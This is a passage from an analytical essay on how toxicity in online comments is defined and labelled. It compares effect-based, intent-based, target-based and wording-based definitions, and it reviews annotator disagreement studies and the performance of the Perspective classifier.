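It is also much harder to judge. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal case *Greasley-Adams v Royal Mail Group Limited* (2023), the driver's original hearing had taken seven days, though harassment was only one of his claims. An annotator has only a single comment without its context. A simpler substitute would be to also ask annotators who expect people to leave whether those people would have good reason to. Even then, the majority would have to recognise that a hurt they may never have felt is reasonable.

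The driver learned what colleagues were saying about him only during an internal investigation, and the tribunal that first heard his case held that their remarks could have the prohibited effect only insofar as he knew about them. Perspective, by contrast, can score a comment before anybody has read it, so its score must describe an effect the comment could have. Conversation AI therefore refers to a comment's "potential impact on a conversation".

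### Stress instead of leaving

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023), in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, call Jigsaw's definition vague and object that it offers no quantitative measure and relies on "highly subjective cultural terms". They think toxicity detection exists to save people from stress, so they define toxicity as causing stress by contradicting accepted morality and norms of interaction, given the situation and the surrounding words. The word "fag" breaks a norm when someone uses it as an insult for a gay man, but not when a British person announces a "fag break" to go for a cigarette.

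Stress is an attractive criterion because researchers can measure it physically, through hormones in blood or saliva, heart rate or pupil size. For large amounts of text, Berezin and colleagues suggest a proxy in which a language model looks for other people's negative reactions and identifies the norm somebody broke.

The complaint about numbers is weak, because a site can use its logs to estimate the share of readers who leave, which is easier than collecting saliva to measure stress. "Likely" does need a figure, but adding one only changes the wording. The proposed alternative relies on "accepted morality", which depends on culture at least as much as "rude" does. It also defines toxicity by its effect, since stress is something readers experience. The disagreement is therefore about which effect matters. Berezin and colleagues have a point here, because some people can't leave. A journalist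 whose job includes answering comments may read insults all day and still stay in the discussion.

Their later framework is more careful. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, which they revised in October 2026, assign toxicity to an event instead of a text. An event eₐ consists of a communicative act, its context and an audience member a. Its toxicity is

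τ(eₐ) = g(ν(eₐ), σ(eₐ))

Here ν is how strongly this person perceives a violation of norms and σ is how much stress the event causes them, both from 0 to 1. The function g must never fall when ν or σ rises, and it must be 0 when either is 0. For example, g could be the product of the two or the smaller of them. The toxicity for the group is then a weighted average of g over the audience.

Take the comment "Another expert who can't read a bus timetable" and three invented readers:

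| Reader | ν | σ | ν × σ | Smaller of ν and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "expert" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| A regular who finds it rude but shrugs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| A bus driver who has just lost his job and sees nothing rude in it | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | | **0.27** | **0.30** |

The bus driver's distress is real, but it does not count toward toxicity because he perceives no violation. Requiring both distress and a perceived violation has the same effect as the "and" in Jigsaw's published definition.

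It doesn't solve the problem in the case of the man with the roses, though. A homophobic reader may perceive a violated norm and feel real stress, so the comment would get a high score from him. The framework allows the system's builders to prevent this by taking the norms from the site's rules, but then somebody has again decided which reactions are justified.

Berezin and colleagues also insist that a system must specify whose interpretation it estimates, a demand that applies to every definition by effect. If the "expert" counts twice as much as each of the others, the averages in the table rise to about 0.38 and 0.43, a bigger change than switching from one formula to the other.

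Measuring stress raises problems that counting departures largely avoids. A system that measures people's emotional reactions needs sensitive data about them, and Berezin and colleagues warn that others could use their framework to justify surveillance. They also concede that stress may coincide with a comment without being caused by it. Counting departures has the same weakness, since people also leave discussions for unrelated reasons.

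### Inventing a reader

When Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tried to apply the definition in *Critical Perspectives*, they found that it leaves much open to interpretation. They wrote SASS, a benchmark of 250 short examples, to expose Perspective's weaknesses. Its ten categories include blackmail, sarcasm and gaslighting (manipulating people into doubting their own judgement). The three of them rated each example from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to make a user leave.

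To do this consistently, they asked whether *any* person or group, even a minority, would be likely to leave. They also imagined a context that made leaving more likely and assumed that the writer was knowingly malicious.

The last assumption brings in intent, which the definition was meant to do without, but Piedras and colleagues needed it because they were judging sentences without context. One of their gaslighting examples is "You shouldn't think that way," which a friend might say to comfort you or a manipulative partner might say to make you doubt yourself. A reader in a real discussion would know which of them was speaking, or would at least have earlier remarks to go on. A definition based on intent wouldn't have helped Piedras and colleagues, since a sentence without context doesn't reveal its author's purpose.

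Their first assumption, by contrast, exposes a gap in Jigsaw's wording. If one reader in ten would leave the discussion, the comment can count as toxic under SASS, while a Perspective score of 0.1 would be a good estimate of that share. Piedras and colleagues think Jigsaw should either state that it follows majority opinion or give minority annotations more weight.

This complicates their results, which look bad for Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught only 5 percent of the comments that they considered toxic. Their examples of sexual harassment got an average score of 21.9 percent from Perspective and 80 percent from the three raters. However, in the categories meant to slip past Perspective, they had picked 15 of the 25 examples because it scored them below 0.5. The people who labeled the examples had also written them, with a more easily hurt reader in mind than the one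 in Perspective's definition. Still, Perspective gave 22.9 percent to "You look so good in that dress, and probably even better with it off," which is too low even if the reader isn't unusually sensitive.

The assumptions also don't settle how to treat swearing. Piedras and colleagues treat friendly swearing as harmless and rate examples of it close to 0. Yet some people surely would leave a discussion because of it, and under the first assumption they should count. Piedras and colleagues write that it isn't clear how to resolve this conflict.

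### What the word "toxic" can hide

Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie (2023) argue in *Health and toxicity in content moderation* that the metaphor of health and toxicity makes decisions about speech seem legitimate while sidestepping "the hardest problems in democratic governance". Their evidence includes interviews with volunteer moderators of Facebook groups. According to Iyer (2024), in *Examining the Use of the Words "Health" and "Toxicity" in Content Moderation*, these moderators used "toxic" for a single exchange, a person or a whole group. One refused certain posts without being able to explain why they "will go bad", and calling them toxic made this hunch seem more authoritative. Another knew the word only from talk about romantic relationships.

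Jigsaw's definition can be precise even if moderators use the word "toxicity" loosely, just as "work" has a precise meaning in physics despite its everyday uses. But the question Jigsaw gave crowdworkers included the everyday words "toxicity" and "healthy", so their existing associations with those words could affect their answers. A moderator may also mistake "toxicity 0.9" for a verdict when it is a prediction. A more neutral name would remove most of this problem.

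It would not answer the political part of the objection. Gibson and colleagues argue that diagnosing toxicity makes platforms look like benevolent doctors rather than companies that share responsibility for the strife. This applies to any score for single comments, including a score for malicious intent, because no such score can show that a site's design started the quarrel. A site that could predict perfectly who will leave would also still have to decide whom it should try to keep.

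Measuring toxicity by whether people leave a discussion works worst where nobody wants to leave. *Operationalising toxicity in the manosphere* distinguishes incivility, the harm that members perceive inside their community, from toxicity, the capacity for harm outside it. It discusses r/MGTOW, a Reddit forum for "Men Going Their Own Way", who avoid relationships with women. A contemptuous post about women there might drive away no members and even attract a few. Jigsaw's definition can't cover the harm to women outside the forum, because they can't leave a discussion they never joined. A definition by effect could cover it if it included effects on outsiders, such as fear.

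## The case for judging intention, target and kind of language

Whether a comment drives readers away doesn't establish whether it was malicious or kind. Jigsaw's definition doesn't depend on what the writer meant, whom the comment was aimed at or what kind of language it used. Each of these criteria has defenders who would make it the main test of toxicity, or at least part of it.

### Six comments about a cycle lane

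Suppose a local news site hosts a discussion about a new cycle lane, and we know what every commenter was thinking and who left the discussion afterwards.

| Comment | Did the writer mean harm? | Aimed at | Insulting or profane words? | Did anyone leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're an idiot, Martin." | Yes | A participant | Yes | Yes, Martin and two bystanders |
| "Whoever called Ana 'a stupid cow' should apologise." | No | The person who insulted Ana | Yes, in a quotation | No |
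| "Fucking brilliant idea, Tom!" | No | A participant | Yes | No |
| "Perhaps your family would feel more at home in another country." | Yes | A participant and her ethnic group | No | Yes, the woman who received it |
| "At least your brother died doing what he loved." | No | A participant | No | Yes, the grieving sister |
| "The mayor has the brains of a traffic cone." | Yes | A third party | Yes | No, everyone laughed |

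The insult to Martin is toxic by every test, and it is the only comment for which judging the wording gives the same result as judging the effect on readers. A site that hides comments containing insulting or profane words would hide the defence of Ana and the praise for Tom, but leave up the comment in which someone tells a woman she doesn't belong.

Judging by intention gives the same result as judging by effect on readers for four of the six comments. The results differ for the condolence, which was kindly meant but drove a grieving woman away, and for the cruel joke about the mayor, which drove nobody away.

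Knowing the target is useful only after some other test has identified a comment as an attack, because all six comments are aimed at somebody, even the one that praises Tom. A site might then act on the insult to Martin, who has to read it, and ignore the one about the mayor, who will probably never see it.

The last column lists only departures. Jigsaw's published definition, which joins its conditions with "and", would cover the insult to Martin and the remark about another country, which is disrespectful however politely the writer put it. The later instructions for annotators, which join the conditions with "or", would also cover the joke about the mayor, as well as the condolence if annotators guessed its effect.

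These examples exaggerate the disagreement. Real discussions contain plenty of plain insults, and far more comments that no definition would catch.

### What the writer meant

Platforms' own rules often mention intention. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) reviews these rules and 42 English-language datasets for training abuse detectors. Instagram, for example, may allow hate speech that somebody shares to challenge it, and asks users to make that intent clear. Twitter's rule on "hateful entities" covers those that promote hateful conduct "systematically and intentionally". A detector that ignores intention can't enforce such rules properly.

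Wang and colleagues also cite TikTok, but its rule supports them less well. It covers content that "intends to or does attack" people for attributes such as race or religion, so an attack counts even if nobody intended one. The "purpose or effect" test in British harassment law works the same way.

Fairness to the writer is one reason to consider intention, and a better one than the fact that platforms mention it. A site that warned the author of the condolence about toxic behaviour would be treating a kind man as an abuser. Defenders of Jigsaw's definition can answer that the score describes the comment, and that moderators should consider the writer separately. But sites often use the same score for both purposes. With Talk's default settings, a site immediately warns the writer of any comment that scores above 0.8.

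Another reason is that people can follow a rule about intention. A commenter usually knows whether she is trying to humiliate someone, but she can't know how many strangers will close the page. Wang and colleagues add that requiring intent narrows the range of posts a platform may remove, which makes the removals easier to justify.

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something, the illocutionary act, from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it, the perlocutionary act. When the commenter writes "Perhaps your family would feel more at home in another country," his illocutionary act is telling a woman that she doesn't belong, and his perlocutionary act is driving her out of the discussion. Both depend on a locutionary act, the production of a meaningful sentence.

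In these terms, Jigsaw defined toxicity by a perlocutionary effect. Threatening someone is an illocutionary act, and matching a comment against a list of banned words tests only the locution.

Austin's distinction also suggests a way to judge what writers do without reading their minds. Someone who says "I promise" has made a promise even if he secretly plans to break it, because the words, the conventions for using them and the situation make it one. Likewise, a moderator could ask what a sensible participant would think the writer of a comment was doing, which is easier than finding out what the writer privately wanted.

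Judging intention still requires knowing the situation. Wang and colleagues give the example "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again". ToxicBERT, a freely available classifier, flags this as toxic and threatening, although between housemates it is a complaint about the washing-up.

According to Wang and colleagues, proof of intent in law often rests on either purpose (a conscious desire to bring something about) or knowledge (an awareness that it will probably happen, combined with indifference). A forum regular might greet newcomers with "Did you even read the article?" without wishing to drive them away. But if a moderator tells him that half of them never come back, and he carries on because he doesn't care, he now acts with knowledge. If intention includes knowledge, judging intention becomes much closer to judging effect, at least for people who have learned what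 their comments do.

Wanting to provoke people isn't always malicious, either. *Trawling for Trolling* (2020) gives trolling its own category, for content meant to be disruptive, inflammatory or mildly insulting, and criticizes most datasets for ignoring it. The joke about the mayor might belong there. With only a yes-or-no question about harmful intent, the joke goes in the same category as the insult to Martin.

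The main difficulty is that short texts rarely reveal what their writers intended, as Wang and colleagues accept. The instructions or definitions for 20 of the 42 datasets in their review mentioned intent. But according to the review's table, 12 of those 20 gave annotators neither the surrounding conversation nor any details about the post or its author. Those annotators had to guess the intention from the post alone. Only three datasets mentioned intent, supplied context and asked who the target was.

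Several people may also post the same text with different intentions. One person writes a racist joke, another reposts it with approval and a third reposts it in disgust.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a site could ask people to state their purpose when they post certain kinds of content, which would give moderators some evidence and writers a chance to think again. Trolls can lie, so this would mostly help honest people whose comments look worse than they are, such as whoever quoted the insult to Ana. In the journal version of the review, *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) also say that they don't consider intent the only or the best approach everywhere, since some frameworks give priority to observable harm.

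*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence on whether annotators agree about intentions. The team, which included Dixon and others from Google and Jigsaw, had 588 crowdworkers judge 44,355 comments from the website of the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper. One question was "Is the intention of this comment to insult, antagonize, provoke, or troll other users?" Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on this question was 0.39, the highest for any of the seven labels. The lowest was 0.26, for whether the comment had a place in a healthy online conversation.

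People agreed more about intention than about a comment's overall healthiness, which is encouraging for those who want to judge intention, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Crowdworkers had to answer at least 78 percent of hidden test questions correctly, and Price and colleagues included very few tests of healthiness because they wanted to leave that judgement open. The screening therefore removed people with unusual ideas about the other attributes but mostly kept those with unusual ideas about healthy conversation.

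More importantly, nobody asked the commenters what they had meant. The alpha of 0.39 measures how much crowdworkers agree about how a comment looks. They could all agree that the housemate's threat is hostile and still be wrong about what the housemate meant.

### Whom the comment is aimed at

By 2017, researchers were using terms such as "hate speech" and "cyberbullying" so inconsistently that one team's hate speech was merely another's offensive language. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, proposed to sort abuse by two questions instead. Is it directed at a specific person or entity, or at a generalised group? And is it explicit or implicit? The answers give four kinds of abuse, shown here with examples that they collected from earlier research:

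| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | "Go kill yourself" | "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!" |
| **Generalised** | A call to kill all the gay people in Tel Aviv | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

The compliment about intelligence was a sarcastic response to a beauty pageant contestant who had answered a question badly. Without that background, it looks harmless.

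Identifying the target of abuse has practical uses. Someone who receives abuse can report it, but abuse of a whole group may have no particular victim to complain. People who abuse transgender people also use different words from people who abuse Latin Americans, and Waseem and colleagues argue that a classifier will learn these patterns better if its training data separates them. A site that wants to help the victim also can't identify them from a toxicity score.

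They also expect annotators to agree more easily when there is an identifiable victim. As evidence, they compare 93 percent agreement in a study of cyberbullying with kappas of about 0.60 to 0.80 in studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech. But the percentage, unlike the kappas, includes agreement by luck. If bullying was as common in that study as attacks were in the Wikipedia data, luck alone would again produce 79 percent agreement, and 93 percent would correspond to a kappa of

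(0.93 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) ≈ 0.67

This is within the range for the other tasks, so these numbers don't show that the idea is right. It may well be, since "Is this an attack on Martin?" seems easier to answer than "Is this an attack on immigrants?"

*Ex Machina*'s annotators had ticked boxes for attacks on the recipient and on third parties, which the team then left unused. The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) was the first large collection to make the target part of the published labels. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, had crowdworkers label 14,100 tweets at three levels:

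- **Level A** asks whether the tweet is offensive, meaning that it contains profanity or a targeted offence, which may be veiled.
- **Level B** asks whether an offensive tweet insults or threatens someone, or is just untargeted swearing.
- **Level C** asks whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event.

Of the 4,640 offensive tweets, 2,507 targeted an individual, 1,152 a group and 430 something else. The other 551 had no target. One of these was a complaint about the "WORST EXPERIENCE OF MY FUCKING LIFE".

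The levels let users of the data decide what matters. "Fucking brilliant idea, Tom!" would be offensive at Level A because of its wording, but untargeted at Level B. A site that allows swearing can ignore such comments.

However, Level C does not separate abuse of a participant from abuse of someone outside the conversation, the difference that matters most for keeping people in a discussion. Its "individual" can be a famous person or a participant, so Martin and the mayor get the same label. A later collection of Reddit posts does make this distinction, according to Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*.

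Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, accidentally provide a test of whether having a target shows that the writer meant harm. They noticed that definitions of "offensive" tend to depend on the wording and on how the receiver feels, whereas definitions of "abusive" imply that the writer intends to hurt. They therefore re-annotated each offensive tweet in OLID as explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive.

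Of the 4,400 offensive tweets in OLID's training data, 1,651, or 38 percent, turned out not to be abusive. Combining the old and new labels gives:

| OLID's label | Abusive | Not abusive | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 2,555 | 1,321 | 66% |
| Untargeted | 194 | 330 | 37% |

So a target is some evidence of abuse, but a third of the targeted tweets were not abusive. Caselli and colleagues define abuse as always having a target, so either they or OLID's crowdworkers must have misjudged the 194 tweets labelled abusive but untargeted.

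The 38 percent is probably a little too high, because Caselli and colleagues told annotators to choose "not abusive" whenever they couldn't interpret a tweet without more context. "I miss you bitch!!" got this label because it could be a threat or a message to a friend. Quoted abuse also counted as not abusive unless the writer seemed to agree with it, which is the right result for the defence of Ana. The decisions were also hard, since three of the researchers who labelled 100 tweets separately reached a kappa of only 0.61, which rose to 0.86 only after they discussed their disagreements.

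Many targets are also hard to identify. In the remark about mowing lawns, "them" refers to an ethnic group that the sentence never names. The rules for a later competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), state that an individual target can be implicit. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) describes a more difficult case. Female politicians may receive more personal abuse than other politicians because they are women, even if no single insult mentions their gender. An annotator who sees one of these insults will reasonably label it as an attack on an individual, because the attack on a group becomes visible only when someone counts the insults.

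It is also not always obvious what should count as a target. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues exclude attacks on concepts, such as belief systems, countries and ideologies, so that people remain free to criticise them. This exclusion makes sense for a comment that calls a religion's teachings false, but a writer can also abuse believers by attacking their religion. A moderator who suspects this has to judge the writer's intention again.

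### What kind of language it uses

Jigsaw used these other criteria to define Perspective's sub-attributes. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) quote the definitions in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*. Profanity means swear words or other obscene language, so it depends only on wording. An insult is an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment towards a person or group, and an identity attack targets someone because of their identity, so both need a target. A threat "describes an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence". Of these definitions, only the one for severe toxicity mentions people leaving a discussion.

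The definition of a threat refers to the intention the text describes, which may not be the writer's real intention. The housemate's sentence describes an intention to kill, so it fits the definition even though she has no such plan.

Separate scores for sub-attributes such as profanity and insult would let a site allow swearing but act on insults, which it can't do with a single toxicity score. The site could also tell people why it had hidden their comments. A writer who is told that his comment contains a threat knows what to correct, but if he is told only that it might make people leave, he may argue about whether it would.

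In the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw released for a public competition, Fortuna and colleagues found 317 obscene comments, 301 insults, 54 identity attacks and 22 threats that were not labeled "toxic". They call this inconsistent, because the competition's instructions present these categories as types of toxicity. But if toxicity means driving people away, an obscene comment among friends need not be toxic. The missing labels on the 22 threats are harder to defend, since a credible threat gives people good reason to leave.

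Sorting comments by kind of language works only if someone can recognise the kinds. Word lists are the simplest method and can be surprisingly effective. Caselli and colleagues describe a system, entered in a competition based on OLID, that labelled a tweet offensive if it contained any of 563 listed words. About two thirds of the tweets it flagged were offensive, but it found only 53 percent of the offensive ones.

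How much abuse a word list misses depends heavily on the comments. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) compares two collections of abuse related to COVID-19. In one, 85 percent of the abusive posts were explicit, meaning they contained profanity, an insult or rudeness recognisable without knowing about the pandemic. In the other, 8 percent were. A typical implicit example was "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". A word list might do well on the first collection but would be nearly useless on the second.

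Researchers can easily overlook this weakness, because many of them find abusive posts by searching for abusive words. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) points out that this method fails to gather a representative sample of implicit abuse. A word list therefore performs better in tests than it would on a real site.

Lists also flag harmless comments, such as the praise for Tom. Some training data create the same risk. Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed 63 datasets and found some that label comments as uncivil based on tone alone.

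Price and colleagues tried to name kinds of hostility that no word list can capture. Besides antagonism and open hostility, their annotators looked for condescension, dismissiveness, sarcasm and unfair generalisations. The team believed that many of the comments that deter people are subtle ones like these. The annotators found condescension in 5.5 percent of the newspaper comments and open hostility in 2.5 percent.

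Their annotators didn't seem to share this belief. Comments they considered unhealthy were often antagonistic or hostile, but the link with the subtler attributes was weak. Perspective's toxicity scores showed a similar pattern. Perhaps condescension is part of a normal argument and few people mind it. Or perhaps a crowdworker who spends 12 seconds on a comment doesn't notice how unpleasant it would be to receive. The labels don't show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded who left the discussions.

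Classifying by kind of language lets annotators call a comment condescending without deciding whether condescension drives people away, which researchers can then investigate separately. Jigsaw's question combines the kind of language with its effect, so an annotator who misjudges the effect also mislabels the comment.

The subtler kinds are difficult for machines, though. Price and colleagues trained a neural network on their labels, and it did better than a typical crowdworker on every attribute except sarcasm, where its AUC was 0.64 against the crowdworker's 0.72. Sarcasm is also hard to define by its language, because the same words can be sincere.

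### How much the choice matters in practice

Researchers don't use the names of these definitions consistently. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions of those four terms from 23 papers. "Toxic" can mean likely to make someone leave a discussion, as Jigsaw uses it, or likely to "poison" a conversation, which includes provoking aggressive replies. A German competition used it to mean uncivil, a category that covered sarcasm and shouting in capital letters. One paper defined an abusive tweet as one "sounding dangerous".

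The papers also contradict each other on how the terms relate. Fortuna and colleagues treat toxicity as a type of offensive speech, while another paper treats offensive speech as a type of toxicity. Pachinger and colleagues took some of these relations from passing remarks, so a few of the contradictions may just reflect careless writing. But a researcher who merges two datasets because both use the label "toxic" could easily be combining a measure of effect on readers with a measure of rudeness.

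Fortuna and colleagues looked for such differences in the comments themselves by averaging the word embeddings of the comments in each category of six datasets. The averages for "toxicity" in the Wikipedia comments and "aggression" in a set of Facebook posts were far apart, although both are supposed to be general terms for hostile behaviour. This doesn't prove that the definitions caused the difference, since people write differently on Wikipedia and Facebook. The averages for the Wikipedia categories were mostly close to one another, which suggests that the source of the comments matters a good deal.

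A better test is how well a classifier trained on one definition does on another. In 2019, the Conversation AI team entered Perspective, without extra training, in a competition based on OLID. It came 12th out of 103, as Fortuna and colleagues report. Its F1 score was 0.79, and the winner, which had trained on OLID, got 0.83. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) Perspective did nearly as well as the winner even though Jigsaw's definition depends on readers leaving and OLID's depends on profanity and targeted offence.

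One explanation is that Perspective mostly learned to recognise rude language, as one would expect if its annotators considered rudeness enough to make a comment toxic. Another is that OLID contains many easy cases. Caselli and colleagues found a swear word or slur in 66 percent of the offensive tweets in OLID's training data. A site's choice of definition makes little difference for comments like the insult to Martin.

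When Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective's toxicity classifier on all six datasets, its results varied much more. It did well on comments labelled toxic or offensive and badly on those labelled as threats, racism or aggression. This is partly because threats are so rare that even a few false alarms outnumber them, which lowers the F1 score even for a good classifier.

Rarity is a less likely explanation for Perspective's trouble with aggression, because most of the Facebook posts contained some. The posts were labelled separately for overt and covert aggression, which includes satire, rhetorical questions and insincerely polite attacks. Perspective recognised covert aggression less well, so a site that relied on the score would be more likely to miss a covert attack, such as a suggestion that a family might feel more at home in another country, than an open one.

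## Whose reaction counts as the effect

If a comment politely suggests that a family might feel more at home in another country, most people could read it and carry on with the discussion, but a member of that family might leave. A definition that depends on readers leaving therefore needs to specify which readers count, and Jigsaw's published wording refers only to "someone", "people" or "you". In practice, the readers were the crowdworkers who passed the screening test, and each of their answers counted equally.

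### Two annotators out of ten

Suppose somebody in the cycle lane discussion asks a woman from an Asian family, "Where are you really from?" Ten annotators read the comment. Eight think it is small talk. The other two come from Asian families, have heard the question all their lives and would leave the discussion. The same ten then read "Damn, that's a lovely bike," and this time two of the eight would leave because they can't stand swearing.

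| Label | "Where are you really from?" | "Damn, that's a lovely bike." |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the two from Asian families | 1 | 0 |
| Mean of the other eight | 0 | 0.25 |

Under the majority label, both comments count as harmless. The mean, which equals the share label here, shows that somebody objected but not who, so a classifier would learn to score the two comments the same. Only the group-specific labels show that the first comment would make every panel member from the group it singles out leave the discussion.

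The example also overstates how well the mean usually reflects the group's reaction, because a fifth of the annotators came from that group. If the group makes up 5 percent of all annotators, a random panel of ten will include none of its members 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). For a panel of four, the usual size in the Civil Comments data, the figure is 81 percent. The label would average 0.05 over many panels. Such comments could drive away all of a site's Asian readers while scoring close to zero for toxicity, although Jigsaw built Perspective partly to stop abuse from forcing marginalised people offline.

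Group-specific labels can also mislead, because two people are a tiny sample and a third might not have minded the comment. Whether these labels are worth the effort depends on how much groups differ.

### What 17,280 people found toxic

For *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. Each participant typically rated 20 comments from a set of 107,620 posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each comment. The researchers asked "How toxic do you personally find this comment?", with five answers from "not at all" to "extremely". They also asked whether participants would want to see the comment and whether it should be allowed online, but did not ask whether it would make them leave the discussion.

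All five people gave the same rating to only 15 percent of the comments. This exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary comments, because Kumar and colleagues chose more of the kind that had divided participants in a pilot study. Ratings also varied systematically with participants' traits. The table gives the odds that a participant with each trait rated a comment at least "moderately toxic", relative to a comparison group and holding the other traits constant.

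| Participant | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important to them | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been the target of similar comments | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Has seen similar comments before | Has not | 0.78 |

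An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if people who aren't LGBTQ+ call 30 percent of the comments toxic, otherwise similar LGBTQ+ people would call about 41 percent toxic.

Being a target of abuse seems to make people more sensitive to it, while seeing a lot of it seems to make them less sensitive. However, participants answered the questions about their experiences after rating the comments, so someone who had just called twelve comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target.

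The figure for religion is a problem for the idea of giving more weight to the most sensitive readers, because the most sensitive group here is the devout, whom people don't usually have in mind when they worry about online abuse. A better reason to favour the two annotators from Asian families is that "Where are you really from?" is aimed at people like them. But then the definition no longer depends on effect alone, because somebody has to identify the target, which Jigsaw's definition leaves out, before choosing the reader.

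Differences between readers also can't explain all of Perspective's errors. About half of its verdicts were wrong even at scores of 0.9 or more. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that Perspective had scored far too high, and 82 of them contained swearing that hardly bothered anyone. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, although every participant who rated it found it not at all toxic, so choosing different readers from among them wouldn't change the verdict. Of 100 comments that Perspective had scored far too low, 39 were attacks on women, minorities or LGBTQ people.

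### Asking the people under discussion

Jigsaw itself studied whether annotators should belong to the groups that comments mention. Goyal and colleagues recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35, one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither. Five people from each pool judged each of 25,500 Civil Comments posts. A third of the posts mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people. The test used to screen annotators left out ambiguous examples about these groups, so that annotators wouldn't learn a "correct" answer to the question under study.

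Overall, the pools hardly differed. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 1.05 times the control pool's, so if the control pool called 30 percent of comments toxic, the LGBTQ pool would call 31 percent toxic. The difference for the African American pool was smaller and could be due to chance. Gaps were larger for some sub-attributes. The African American pool's odds of seeing a threat were 1.4 times the control pool's, but it was slightly less likely to see an insult.

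The LGBTQ difference is much smaller than in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. The comments were different, but the questions probably mattered too. Kumar and colleagues asked what people personally found toxic, while Jigsaw asked whether a comment was "likely to make people leave a discussion". An LGBTQ annotator may be hurt by a comment and still judge, correctly, that most people would stay. The screening test also favours people who already think alike. If these explanations are right, Jigsaw's procedure suppresses some of the differences between readers before anyone averages the answers.

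The small overall difference also hides larger ones that cancel out. On about 12 percent of comments, a specialised pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, in either direction about equally often. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned an identity, compared with 49 percent of those on which the pools' means were identical. Some of this is luck, since any two groups of five people will sometimes differ by a point, particularly on contentious subjects such as race. But luck is a poor explanation for the examples that Goyal and colleagues picked from the 100 largest gaps:

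| Comment | Perspective | Control pool calling it toxic | Specialised pool calling it toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder that "the killer was black and the victims were white" | 0.38 | 0% | 100% (African American) |
| A sarcastic guess that a white man who shot two policemen will be called "mentally ill", not a terrorist | 0.78 | 100% | 0% (African American) |
| A claim that homosexuality is a deviation from normal behaviour | 0.74 | 0% | 100% (LGBTQ) |
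| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." | 0.50 | 80% | 0% (LGBTQ) |

In the second and fourth rows, the control annotators objected to comments that the people concerned didn't mind. The controls seem to have reacted to a mention of race or sexuality and missed the sarcasm or the sympathy. So besides being easier to offend, members of a group may be better at telling an insult from a complaint about insults, which is another reason to ask them.

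Goyal and colleagues then trained a classifier on each pool's answers and tested all three on HateCheck, a collection of short test cases for hate speech detectors. The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool had an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.746 for the control pool, 0.709 for the African American pool and 0.664 for Perspective, which had far more training data. On the Civil Comments test set, Perspective led with 0.974 and the LGBTQ pool's classifier came last with 0.869. General crowdworkers had labelled that test set, so a classifier trained to predict LGBTQ readers' reactions would lose points wherever the two groups disagree. A site that wants to know whether specialised pools help must therefore decide whose labels to test against.

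### Beliefs and identities

People who share a race or a sexual orientation don't necessarily share opinions. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) compared how well identities and beliefs predict ratings. In the study, 641 Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a family of dialects common among Black Americans) and five merely contained swearing.

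Black participants rated the anti-Black posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.59. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, tended to rate the posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Scores on that scale account for about 26 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings (the square of the correlation), while whether a participant was Black or white accounts for about 1 percent.

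Part of this result is close to circular, because one of the posts asks why there is no white history month, and people who agree with a complaint are unlikely to be offended by it. The result still matters for labelling because it means a panel's politics can change a label more than its racial mix does.

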